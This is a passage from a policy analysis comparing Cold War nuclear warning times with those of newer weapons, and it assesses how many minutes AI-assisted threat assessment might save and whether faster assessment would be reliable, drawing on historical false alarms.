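A Soviet ICBM needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States, which at first could not detect the launch. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a set of radars that began operating in the early 1960s, would detect the warheads about halfway through their flight, leaving about 15 minutes. The planning board asked whether the United States should revise its doctrine "in the light of decreased reaction time". Lowther and McGiffin raised much the same question almost sixty years later. The board noted that a president could recall bombers but not missiles, and considered it essential not to launch missiles on a false warning.

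Officials disagreed about what 15 minutes would allow. Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* calls them "precious moments" for preparing and starting reprisals. In November 1961 McNamara assured Senator John Stennis that this was enough time to assess the warning, hold an emergency conference with the president and transmit an order. He added that all the bombers on alert, every Atlas E missile and a third of the Atlas D missiles could leave before the attack landed. But when General Bernard Schriever used launch on warning to justify infrared satellites, McNamara was "furious", according to a witness. He replied that the United States would never launch on warning while he was defense secretary and Kennedy was president, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles.

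The satellites entered service in the early 1970s and nearly doubled the warning of an ICBM attack, although the missiles' speed had not changed. The Soviet Union later had a similar system. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records a 1992 interview with Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet rocket forces. He said that satellites detected an attack about 30 minutes before impact and radars confirmed it about 14 minutes before. An order reached the launch sites in 13 seconds, and the missiles needed about a minute to get ready. On these figures, leaders could have taken ten minutes to decide after radar confirmation and still had almost three minutes to spare. Korobushin had been responsible for the control systems, so he may have described them at their best.

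### Submarines off the coast

A submarine cuts a missile's flight time by launching it closer to the target. The CIA's *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) estimated that the Soviet SS-N-8 would take about 13 minutes to fly 2,300 km, the shortest distance its guidance was designed for. The newer SS-N-18 would take 13 to 15 minutes to fly 2,700 to 3,000 km.

Thirteen minutes is also the gap in Blair's timeline between the president's deadline and the warheads' arrival, so against an attack this fast the president would have to order the silo missiles to launch at the moment the submarine fired. A 1975 RAND report, among the National Security Archive's documents, estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude only about seven minutes after the president's decision. That would move the deadline to about minute 6, still before the briefing ends in Blair's account.

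Soviet submarine missiles were not accurate enough to seriously threaten the silos, so American planners worried more about attacks on bombers and command centres. But the Strategic Air Command, which then controlled American bombers and ICBMs, also feared that submarine missiles exploding over the ICBM fields could prevent the Minuteman missiles from launching. Its 1968 history called "a fire on warning doctrine" the best military answer.

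A depressed trajectory could shorten the flight further. In the method the CIA considered most effective, the missile would climb steeply out of the atmosphere and then pitch down, using its remaining thrust to flatten its path. Even so, the SS-N-8 would need more than nine minutes to travel 1,850 km, because it had to sight the stars to correct its aim. The CIA had never seen the Soviets try to minimise a submarine missile's flight time in a test, and was confident it would recognise such a test.

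The CIA also doubted that the missiles could fly this way without a major redesign. The missiles' guidance used essentially the same steering programme at every range. Re-entry at a shallow angle of 5 degrees would heat the inside of one warhead's shell by about 57 degrees Celsius, but Soviet designers appeared to allow a rise of only about 5. A submarine carrying 12 missiles would need four or five minutes to fire them all, so some of the targeted aircraft could escape. Using more submarines would solve this but make American sensors much more likely to detect their approach.

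A decade later, Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, reached a less reassuring conclusion about submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). They calculated flight times, stress on the rocket, heating of the warhead and loss of accuracy for missiles flown on low trajectories, and found that existing American and former Soviet missiles could attack bomber bases up to about 2,000 km away, and possibly 3,000 km. The flights would take about as long as bombers need to escape or ICBMs need to launch. Hitting hardened targets, such as silos, would require a warhead that could steer as it re-entered.

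The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Many of the CIA's objections concerned guidance, and a missile may be fast and strong enough for a low flight but lack the guidance programme to perform one. The studies do seem to differ on whether existing warheads could survive the heat. A test would settle that question, which is why Gronlund and Wright proposed limiting how low a submarine missile could fly in tests. The CIA found no such Soviet test up to 1982, and Wright and Fetter know of no public evidence of one since.

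### Pershing II and Moscow

In the 1980s Soviet leaders had to plan for a similarly short warning. NATO had decided in 1979 to negotiate over the Soviet SS-20 missiles that threatened Western Europe, and to deploy American missiles if the talks failed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Deployment began in 1983. The United States eventually stationed 120 Pershing II ballistic missiles at three bases in West Germany, according to Brookings' *Pershing II Missile Test Launch*.

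Soviet and Western officials gave very different flight times for the Pershing II missile. Time's *The Alliance* reports that Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, rejected a Soviet claim of six minutes and said the flight would take 12 to 15. A British defence minister told Parliament that the missile took about 14 minutes to fly its full range of 1,800 km, according to Hansard (1983), the official record of debates. In a memorandum published as the CIA's *Answer on Pershing II* (1982), the head of the agency's arms control staff estimated that Soviet sites on the Polish border would first detect a Pershing II 8 to 10 minutes before impact. He called this warning "essentially useless" to the Soviet Union.

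The British and CIA figures are compatible because the British one is a flight time and the CIA one is a warning time. If Soviet radars first detected a missile four to six minutes into a 14-minute flight, 8 to 10 minutes would remain. The Soviet figure of six minutes might fit a shorter flight, but not one of 1,800 km.

Whether Pershing II could reach Moscow was also in dispute. Its official range was 1,800 km, and its bases in southern West Germany were about 2,000 km from the city. But according to the CIA memorandum, the manufacturer had originally claimed a potential range of 2,500 km, and the Soviets knew this. The missiles were also mobile, and the eastern edge of West Germany is only about 1,700 to 1,800 km from Moscow, so a cautious Soviet planner could not rule out an attack on the capital even at the official range.

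Vitalii Kataev, who had worked in the defence department of the Communist Party's Central Committee, told Hines and colleagues that the missiles' only possible targets were the leaders in Moscow, because most Soviet missiles were out of their range. The head of the CIA's arms control staff thought Soviet complaints about range and flight time were partly a cover for a greater worry about the missiles' accuracy. Their warheads could steer during re-entry and destroy buried command centres, which the previous Pershing could not do.

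Perle dismissed the idea of a first strike with Pershing II because NATO planned to deploy only 108 missiles. Planners assumed two for each hardened target, so the missiles could hit only 54 targets. That was too few to disarm the Soviet Union, as Perle argued, but a decapitation strike needs far fewer missiles. Wright and Fetter estimate that as few as five warheads, or ten to allow for failures, could hit the main sites from which American leaders would order retaliation.

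### The old and new figures compared

The table compares these figures with those for the new weapons, which come from Tracy and Wright, Wright and Fetter, and the radar calculations in the previous section. For attacks that satellites detect and crews recognise, the warning times are based on recognition four minutes after launch, as in Blair's timeline.

| Weapon | Flight time | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
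| Soviet bomber, 1950s | hours | hours |
| Soviet ICBM, early 1960s, detected only by radar | about 30 minutes | about 15 minutes |
| Soviet ICBM, from the early 1970s | about 30 minutes | about 26 minutes |
| Soviet submarine missile over 2,300 km | about 13 minutes | about 9 minutes |
| Submarine missile on a depressed trajectory over 1,850 km, never known to have flown | more than 9 minutes | more than 5 minutes |
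| Pershing II over 1,800 km | about 14 minutes | 8 to 10 minutes |
| Glide vehicle from Russia to the eastern United States | about 25 minutes | about 21 minutes |
| Fractional orbital weapon that crews recognise | 18.5 minutes | about 14 minutes |
| Fractional orbital weapon that crews take for a satellite | 30 to 70 minutes | at most 3 to 9 minutes |
| Subsonic cruise missile that a ground radar detects at 50 km | up to several hours | about 3 minutes |

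A glide vehicle from Russia, or an orbital weapon that crews recognise, would give the United States more warning than a Soviet submarine missile could have in 1982, and more than Pershing II gave the Soviet Union. The two new cases with the shortest warning also have precedents. The Soviet fractional orbital weapon of the 1960s could have left about three minutes of warning, and NATO deployed ground-launched cruise missiles alongside Pershing II. So Lowther and McGiffin are wrong if they mean that leaders have never before faced warnings of a few minutes.

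Their claim is stronger if they compare today with the years after the Cold War. CIA analysts expected the Soviets to keep developing long-range missiles so that submarines could patrol near their own ports, farther from the United States. As Russian submarines armed with cruise missiles return to the Atlantic and Pacific, American commanders may well have less warning than in 2000, even if they have no less than in 1982.

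### How governments coped without AI

Governments responded to short warning mainly by making themselves less dependent on it. Wright and Fetter describe two American protections against decapitation: aircraft from which leaders could keep operating, and procedures that let the president order a strike before the warheads land. For almost thirty years, until 1990, the Air Force kept a command plane called Looking Glass in the air around the clock. An attack on the Strategic Air Command's headquarters would not have destroyed the plane, however short the warning.

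The same approach protected the weapons. The United States kept bombers on alert and could disperse them in a crisis, and both sides put missiles on submarines. McNamara ruled against deploying warning satellites in 1962 partly because he thought hardened silos made early warning less important.

Schwartz and Horowitz write that every American president from Eisenhower to Reagan also delegated launch authority in some circumstances. According to Blair, whom the National Security Archive cites, the senior commanders who held this authority had to wait for confirmation of an attack. Delegation makes killing the president less useful to an attacker, but it also lets more people start a nuclear war without the president's consent.

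Under President Reagan's nuclear directive in the 1980s, the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner". The aim was to leave Soviet planners unsure whether American missiles would still be in their silos. An official in the Carter administration had written that the president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes, but "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so."

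Arms control removed one of the fastest weapons. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed their Pershing II and SS-20 missiles. This gave Soviet leaders more warning time than any improvement in their computers could have, but the gain depended on both sides keeping to the treaty. The United States withdrew in August 2019, accusing Russia of violating it.

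### What Perimeter automated

The Soviet Union also used automation, in a system called Perimeter. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of it, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders came to fear decapitation in the late 1970s, while NATO was preparing to deploy Pershing II missiles. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), Colonel Valery Yarynich worked on perfecting Perimeter, which went on combat duty in 1985.

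According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone had switched on the Soviet Perimeter system, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If the link was dead, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Field instead describes three officers, who would launch small command rockets that would fly across the country, transmitting launch orders to the remaining Soviet missiles.

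In this account, machines detected the explosion, checked the link and transferred authority, and rockets relayed the order. Someone in authority decided whether to switch the system on, and the officers in the bunker decided whether to launch the command rockets.

Former Soviet insiders disagreed about the second decision. Korobushin told Hines in December 1992 that the system would launch the command rockets by itself, without anyone needing to "push a button". Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist who said he and his subordinates had designed the system, told Hines that they had proposed an automatic trigger and won the approval of two senior officials. According to Surikov, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of Korobushin himself, and it never came into use.

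Both records are based on the interviewers' notes, so neither is conclusive. Surikov's version fits better with West Hawaii Today's description of Perimeter as "partially automatic" and with the later accounts of officers in a bunker.

Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely. A leader with eight minutes' warning might otherwise fear that waiting for certainty would mean losing any chance to retaliate. With Perimeter switched on, the leader could wait to see whether warheads landed, because officers elsewhere could respond if the leadership died. Lowther and McGiffin's system would not wait for an explosion, so it would not give a leader this extra time.

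Field quotes a line from the film *Dr. Strangelove* about the pointlessness of a secret doomsday machine. Secrecy defeats deterrence, since an enemy cannot fear a system it does not know about. It matters less for making Soviet leaders more patient, because only they needed to know that they could wait. But there is little evidence that they became more patient. Korobushin described a force still preparing to launch as soon as radars confirmed an attack, with Perimeter as a backup.

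When asked whether an earthquake could trigger the system, Korobushin said it was off except in a crisis. But a mistake would be most dangerous in a crisis, because people would already be expecting an attack. If Surikov was right, the officers in the bunker would have been the last check.

### Whether the old minutes were enough

The Cold War ended without a nuclear attack, but that is weak evidence that these arrangements were safe, because nobody ever had to use them against one. Some officials at the time thought they were unsafe. William Odom, then on the White House national security staff, argued in 1979 that warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that American ICBMs were under attack. He wanted to cancel the option of launching under attack, partly because the missiles would strike empty Soviet silos. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, called launch on warning "inexcusably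 dangerous" in an intense crisis. Both the United States and the Soviet Union had false alarms.

Short warning also seems to have made Soviet officials more anxious. Kataev said that his department regarded the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" and organised night shifts so that someone was always on duty. According to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"*, a presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with the Soviet Union on "a hair trigger" during Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise.

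Surikov told Hines and colleagues that the basic Soviet position was to strike first, because well-informed leaders doubted that their command links and missiles could survive an attack and still respond. Korobushin insisted that the Soviet Union had prepared only to retaliate. If Surikov was even partly right, short warning and vulnerable command links had pushed the Soviet Union towards pre-emption, so the Cold War is a poor model for managing the same problem today.

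The Cold War precedent is also weaker when attacks with the new weapons are harder to confirm. According to a US Senate committee print from around 1980, satellites would have been the first to detect a Soviet attack. Pave Paws radars on the coasts would then have detected the submarine missiles, and several minutes later the northern radars would have detected the ICBMs. A submarine attack was fast, but both satellites and radar could detect it, as dual phenomenology requires. A glide vehicle's flight lasts almost twice as long, yet radars might not detect it until two or three minutes before impact. A president in 1980 could therefore have had more time after confirmation, despite having less time in total.

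Decapitation was also a danger in the Cold War because there were few command sites, but one protection has since weakened. A command plane is no longer always in the air, so the plane at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska needs enough warning to take off with the head of Strategic Command. Wright and Fetter include Offutt and Joint Base Andrews, where the president's aircraft are kept, among the likely targets of a decapitation strike. They estimate that with less than about ten minutes of warning, the president might be unable to relocate or order a response. Resuming continuous flights would mean the command plane no longer had to take off in time, and it would require no new software. But it would protect the officers on board and not the president, so using the plane after an attack on Washington could again depend on delegated authority or on finding a successor.

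## How many minutes AI could save

Cold War governments mostly coped with short warning times by means other than faster assessment, but faster assessment might still give a president useful time. How much depends on how the half hour of an ICBM attack is spent. Part of it is an unavoidable wait for sensor data, because satellites cannot detect a rocket until it has climbed clear of any cloud, and radars cannot detect a warhead below their horizon. Analysts and computers then need a few minutes to interpret the data. People spend most of the remaining time contacting one another, listening and deciding.

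The table sorts the steps of Blair's timeline by what sets their length.

| Minutes after launch | Step | What sets its length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | The rocket climbs until satellites detect its plume | Physics |
| 1 to 4 | Analysts identify the launch site, booster and path of climb | Data analysis |
| 4 to 10 | Crews report, officers reach the president and advisers, and the head of Strategic Command gives a briefing | People |
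| 10 (in Blair's version, 10 to 15) | Radars detect the warheads | Physics |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates | People |
| 17 to 22 | The war room sends the order and missile crews act on it | People and equipment |
| 22 to 27 | The missiles leave their silos | Equipment |
| 27 to 30 | The warheads arrive | Physics |

People account for 13 of the 17 minutes before the president's deadline, data analysis for three and physics for one.

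### Three minutes at most

If software analysed the satellite data instantly, crews could report a threat at minute 1 instead of minute 4. If every later step took as long as before, the briefing would end at minute 7 instead of minute 10.

The real saving would probably be smaller, because machines already do some of this work. Hays notes that Defense Support Program satellites were using automated recognition in the 1970s to pick missile plumes out of the background. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes today's systems as semi-automated. Some of the three minutes also depends on the rocket, because an ICBM's engines are still burning at minute 1 and how far the missile will fly depends on its speed when they stop. An assessment at minute 1 would be based on the launch site and the first moments of the climb, which may not be enough to distinguish an attack from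 a missile test or a satellite launch.

The next table applies the full three minutes to each kind of attack, using the deadlines for launching the silo missiles worked out earlier.

| Attack | Deadline to launch silo missiles | Minutes lost compared with an ordinary ICBM | End of briefing now | End of briefing with instant analysis | Radar confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM on its usual path | minute 17 | none | minute 10 | minute 7 | minute 10 to 15 |
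| Glide vehicle | minute 12 | 5 | minute 10 | minute 7 | about minute 22 |
| ICBM on a depressed trajectory | minute 8 | 9 | minute 10 | minute 7 | uncertain |
| Fractional orbital weapon that crews recognise | minute 7 | 10 | minute 10 | minute 7 | minute 15 |

In an ordinary ICBM attack, decision time would grow from 8–13 minutes to 11–16 minutes. But all the extra time would come before radars had detected anything. Under the doctrine that Wright and Fetter describe, an order to launch the silo missiles on warning has to wait for radar confirmation. The president would hear the briefing three minutes sooner but would still have seven minutes or fewer between confirmation and the deadline.

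Instant analysis by software would save three minutes, too few to make up for the roughly ten lost to a fractional orbital weapon. Against a glide vehicle, it would recover three of the five lost minutes, but radar confirmation would still come ten minutes after the deadline. Only with a depressed trajectory could the three minutes let the president meet a deadline that would otherwise be missed, with a minute to spare. Even then, radars would have to detect the missile by minute 8, and a lower path generally delays detection.

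Software might also shorten the six minutes between the crews' report and the end of the briefing, for example by connecting the conference call or drafting the briefing. But much of that delay comes from procedure. In Blair's account, the Pentagon's war room may have to ask the defense secretary before it alerts the president. Letting the duty officers call the president directly could save as much time as a new algorithm, without any new technology. Cutting the president's seven minutes of deliberation would defeat the usual purpose of faster software, which is to give leaders time to think.

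### What earlier notice is good for

The three minutes are more useful for actions that do not have to wait for radar. Officers can move the president, get a successor out of Washington or send up the command plane at Offutt on satellite evidence alone, because they can reverse these steps if the warning proves false.

Three more minutes would change little in an ICBM attack, where the roughly 20 minutes between alerting the president and the detonations would become 23. In an open attack with a fractional orbital weapon, 10 minutes would become 13. Wright and Fetter doubt that officers could move the president in less than about 10 minutes, so the extra three could decide whether the president escapes, without requiring anyone to launch sooner.

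Earlier notice also gives people more time to consult. Hays thinks well-designed AI could make warning data clearer, which would allow longer conferences with more people. But leaders would gain nothing if they used the time to act earlier. Hays recommends putting resilience and redundancy ahead of speed, partly because faster automated processing could bypass the sensors that are supposed to corroborate the first report.

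Warning before a launch would be far more useful than an extra three minutes. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, has said that AI can flag signs of change long before an analyst spots them, giving the intelligence agencies more time to warn leaders, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. With hours of warning, leaders could put bombers on alert and move a presidential successor somewhere safe before any missile flew.

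The public evidence for such forecasts is thin. Rhombus Power, which has won a $200 million US Air Force contract for an AI platform to support strategic decisions, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 proved accurate, according to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*. That is 78 percent, but the figure means little unless we know what the company predicted and how easy those events were to foresee. Forecasts that are wrong one time in five may be good enough for moving a successor, but the magazine worries that commanders would also use them for "left of launch" operations, which aim to disable an enemy's missiles before they fly. A mistaken forecast used that way could start a war.

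### Spotting a disguised orbital attack

Software would seem to help more when an attacker disguises a weapon as a satellite, because a defender who misreads the launch loses nearly all the flight time. It could help either at the launch or at the engine burn that brings the weapon down.

Analysts could study each Russian or Chinese launch without AI, because launches are infrequent and there is time to examine each one. Wright and Fetter count 303 launches for 2025. The United States made 193 of them, and it knows what it launches itself. China made 93 and Russia 17, which together come to about two a week. In Wright and Fetter's examples using a single rocket, the weapon's first engine burn comes 21 minutes after a Russian launch or 65 minutes after a Chinese one.

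Early-warning crews lack evidence of what the rocket is carrying. Wright and Fetter built their examples from real missions, including a Russian launch of communications satellites in 2022 and a Chinese test satellite in 2026, and assumed that the attacker would copy the launch site, rocket and orbit. Software trained on past launches would probably classify a good copy as normal, because the attacker would have chosen a launch that looks normal. A late change to the public notice for pilots might raise suspicion, but a person can notice that too. Intelligence about the payload would help more than a better classifier.

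Software might do better with the variation that uses two rockets. In the Chinese example, one weapon circles the Earth for 12.4 hours before coming down on Omaha, near Strategic Command's headquarters, and another for 4.6 hours before coming down on Washington. A program that projected the orbits of all new satellites could detect more than four hours ahead that two of them would pass over the two cities at the same moment. In the Russian example, the second rocket launches only 25 minutes before its weapon starts to descend. But satellites in low orbits constantly pass over every part of the United States, so the coincidence alone would be weak evidence of an attack.

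The burn gives a clearer signal. In the Russian mission that Wright and Fetter copied, the rocket's upper stage fired 34 minutes after launch to raise the satellites' orbit. The weapon would fire at 21 minutes, pushing itself downwards and sideways. In the Chinese case, the real satellite's burns began about 23 hours after launch, while the first weapon would fire after 65 minutes. Software that held each mission's expected timetable could flag such a burn as it began, although an attacker could copy a mission with an earlier burn.

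Wright and Fetter assume that the engine accelerates the weapon at eight times the pull of gravity. The burn would then last about 20 seconds for a target directly under the orbit and about 50 seconds for one well to the side. Once it stopped, sensors could establish that the object was coming down and roughly where. Impact would follow about 4 to 9 minutes after the first burn started. If analysts needed three minutes to interpret the burn, as they do for a launch, one to six minutes would remain before impact. If software recognised the attack as soon as the burn ended, about four to eight would remain.

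Saving two or three minutes matters a great deal when so few are available. But reaching the president can take five minutes in the ordinary timeline, so in the shortest cases the call might still come too late. Software would help mainly if officers could also alert the president within seconds and the alarm could go directly to whoever had to move.

Because there are only about two Russian or Chinese launches a week, the United States could instead treat each one as a possible attack during a severe crisis, and keep a successor with authority to respond away from Washington until the crisis ends. Wright and Fetter recommend making it credible that such a successor would survive. Keeping a successor away from Washington works even if the software never flags the launch.

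### How the United States uses AI in warning

American plans are more modest than the public argument about speed suggests. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on military planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They mention continued work on cybersecurity for the nuclear command system.

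Hays reports work or proposals in several parts of the warning process:

- **Combining sensors.** The military is exploring AI that merges data from different sensors and separates real threats from false ones such as space debris or reflected sunlight. Hays cites a 2024 article from Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment.
- **Classifying objects.** The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings.
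- **Supporting decisions.** AI tools might model how an adversary would react to an American move, or point out options that advisers had missed.

Strategic Command is exploring the last of these. Correll described decision-support and wargaming tools, said that AI would not replace people for key decisions, and acknowledged that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in deploying new technology. According to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), the Pentagon was also seeking AI in September 2026 that could identify such threats, but for missile defence. A tool that distinguishes a warhead from a decoy for an interceptor might later help warning crews, though they would use it to answer a different question. The Pentagon's main projects for linking sensors to weapons are also conventional. Hays thinks their methods are relevant to nuclear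 warning, but notes that the Air Force has not formally brought its own system into nuclear operations.

The United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command, Hays writes. Since 2022, official policy has been to keep people involved in every step critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. ChinaTalk quotes the full policy sentence, which General Cotton repeated to the Senate in 2025. A warning crew's verdict informs the president's decision, so the policy, read plainly, rules out software that declares an attack under way without a person's judgement but allows software that sorts data for a crew. In ChinaTalk, Pranay Vaddi, a former National Security Council official, called the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi "much simpler" and "less expansive", so it may leave more room for automated assessment.

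In the defence law for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's order. Hays rates routine monitoring of sensors and communications links as a low-risk use of AI. He rates software that decides which information commanders see first as medium risk, because it could bias their decisions. He rates automated threat assessment as high risk when it uses opaque or unverified models and shortens the time people have to decide.

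These plans would shorten the data analysis by a few seconds or minutes and perhaps make the result clearer, but none of them would make radar confirmation come sooner.

### A glider that never turns

Researchers have also trained neural networks to predict where a hypersonic weapon will go. If that worked well, crews might learn a glider's target earlier, which would help a president decide how to respond even without radar confirmation.

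Baradaran (2025), in *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures*, combined three kinds of neural network. One detects short patterns in the data, and the other two track how the flight develops over time. Baradaran trained a separate model for each of the missile's three coordinates. The data came from a simulation of a 907 kg missile that starts 80 km up at 5.1 km a second and flies for 300 seconds, with its position updated every tenth of a second. Baradaran trained the models on 80 percent of the data and tested them on the other 20 percent.

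He reported a typical error of 3,330 by one standard measure and 3,110 by another, and an average error of 1.83 percent, which he called highly accurate. He gave no units, but the simulation works in metres, so the network was probably off by about 3 km. That would be a poor result if the network was predicting one step, or a tenth of a second, ahead. A missile at 5.1 km a second moves only about 510 metres in that time, so guessing that it had not moved would have been about six times more accurate. Baradaran did not compare the network with any simpler method, so his results cannot settle how well it predicts.

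The simulation also leaves out the sideways turns that make gliders hard to predict, because Baradaran gave the missile a fixed heading and no equation to change it. He appears to have trained and tested the network on different parts of a single simulated flight.

Baradaran summarises a more ambitious study by Bartusiak and colleagues (2021), which used machine learning to tell types of glide vehicle apart from ballistic warheads, given segments of their trajectories. Its accuracy improved with time after liftoff. Baradaran regards this as a limitation, since defenders need the answer early, but any method that learns from a vehicle's movements must first observe them. He also describes a 2024 method that predicted the flight of three types of glider by modelling how they control their lift and banking, which is closer to the real problem.

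Even excellent predictions of a glider's path would help with interception more than they would help a president. Interception requires predicting the glider's position over the next few seconds, to within a short distance. A president needs to know early on which of several distant targets the glider is heading for, and that may depend on instructions already stored in its guidance system, where no sensor can observe them.

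### Minutes from better sensors

Late radar detection limits launch on warning, so new sensors could add more useful time than faster analysis. A fractional orbital weapon covers about 470 km a minute. To confirm an attack three minutes sooner, the United States would need a radar about 1,400 km farther up the weapon's route, or about 900 km farther up a glider's route, assuming the glider flies at 5 km a second. Radars on ships could fill some gaps during a crisis if planners guessed the route correctly. Wright and Fetter note that the United States built two south-facing warning radars in Georgia and Texas by the mid-1980s but shut them down in 1995.

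Satellites in low orbit could follow a weapon along any route. The many hundreds of satellites that Wright and Tracy described in 2023 would watch in infrared. This suits fast gliders, whose surfaces, at 1,310 to 1,950 kelvin, are very bright and radiate most strongly at wavelengths of about 1.5 to 2.2 micrometres. A fractional orbital weapon coasting at around room temperature would radiate far more faintly, mostly near 10 micrometres. Low satellites would have the best chance of detecting it by looking past the edge of the Earth, against the cold background of space.

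The table compares how many minutes each measure could add if it worked perfectly. The satellite figures assume continuous tracking that begins between minute 4 and minute 7.

| Measure | Earlier first alert | Earlier second source of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Instant analysis of existing satellite data | up to 3 minutes | none |
| Ground radar 1,400 km farther up a fractional orbital weapon's route | none | about 3 minutes |
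| Low-orbit satellites tracking a fractional orbital weapon | none | about 8 to 11 minutes |
| Low-orbit satellites tracking a glide vehicle | none | about 15 to 18 minutes |

If the new satellites watch in infrared, the United States would have to relax its dual phenomenology rule to gain the extra minutes. Radars in orbit would satisfy the rule, but they would have to detect small objects from far away, and a radar's echo weakens with the fourth power of distance. Either kind of network would be expensive, and an enemy could attack it.

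Such a network would make software more useful, because people could not combine data from hundreds of moving satellites into one track by hand in a few minutes. The three minutes saved in the first analysis would also matter more. If a second source confirmed a glider attack at minute 7 and the president's briefing ended then, the president would have five minutes to decide before the deadline at minute 12. On today's timeline, the briefing would end at minute 10, leaving two minutes.

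## Whether faster assessment would be reliable

Saving three minutes helps a president only if the faster assessment is at least as accurate as the one it replaces. If it is less accurate, a false alarm may reach the president before anyone has time to catch the mistake. Past false alarms show how long people took to catch such mistakes and whether software might have done better.

### Four false alarms

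Ambiguous signals were routine for American warning crews during the Cold War. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater, counted 3,703 routine conferences among the command posts between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 to evaluate a possible threat to North America. Satellites had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch, so they also reported other sources of heat.

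Only four events in those 18 months led to a threat assessment conference, the next level up, which brings in the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Two had physical causes. A radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a missile, and one of four missiles fired in a Soviet training exercise produced an unusual projection of where it might land. The other two began in NORAD's own computers.

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive. The attack was a simulation that had reached the live display from software NORAD was testing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) corrects newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but did not get the money.

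According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the test data ran for three minutes and NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that no attack was under way. The Union of Concerned Scientists says NORAD took six minutes and that satellite data did not confirm any missiles. By then, ten fighters had taken off, and the president's command plane had taken off without him on board.

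On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip caused a false alarm of a missile attack on the United States. The best reconstruction is by Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, to check that the lines worked. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. At 2:25 a.m. the Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Two minutes after the first reading, bomber crews were running to their aircraft to start the engines. At 2:28 NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything.

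The alarm nevertheless lasted another half hour. New false numbers appeared, including a count of 220 missiles that had supposedly landed. At 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, and a command plane in the Pacific took off. The last alert ended at 2:58. Three days later NORAD reproduced the error while trying to find its source, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

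One of these alarms also woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. According to Robert Gates, a former member of the White House security staff, an aide named William Odom phoned Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom told him that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) to 3 June 1980. June fits better, because Odom listened to that night's conference call and the screens had shown about 2,000 missiles. If the June date is right, an alarm that NORAD had dismissed within three minutes still came close to reaching the president.

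In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles to the bunker south of Moscow where Stanislav Petrov was in command. The usual explanation is that the satellites mistook sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket plumes. Petrov doubted the satellite system and thought the Americans would not start a war with five missiles. The more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, although they could not have detected real missiles until minutes later. Petrov recalled in interviews that he decided within about five minutes but was sure only after more than 20. If Soviet commanders waited for radar confirmation, as Korobushin said, a wrong report from Petrov would not have led directly to a launch.

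On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a large research rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from northern Norway to study the northern lights. It climbed much like a submarine-launched missile. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the crews. According to the usual accounts, which rely heavily on what Russian officials told journalists, the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, and after about eight minutes officers could tell that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

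| False alarm | What went wrong | Time to judge it false | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | A simulated attack entered the live display | 6 to 8 minutes | Satellites had detected no missiles |
| 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip changed zeros to twos | about 3 minutes at NORAD, 33 until the last alert ended | Direct sensor data showed nothing, and the screens disagreed |
| September 1983 | Satellites reported launches that had not happened | about 5 minutes to decide, more than 20 to be sure | Petrov's doubt, then the lack of any radar track |
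| January 1995 | Notice of a research launch did not reach radar crews | about 8 minutes | Further tracking showed the rocket's path |

In Blair's timeline, officers reach the president between minutes 4 and 9. Most of these corrections took about that long, so a system that only raised the alarm sooner would have sent some of these mistakes to the president before anyone caught them.

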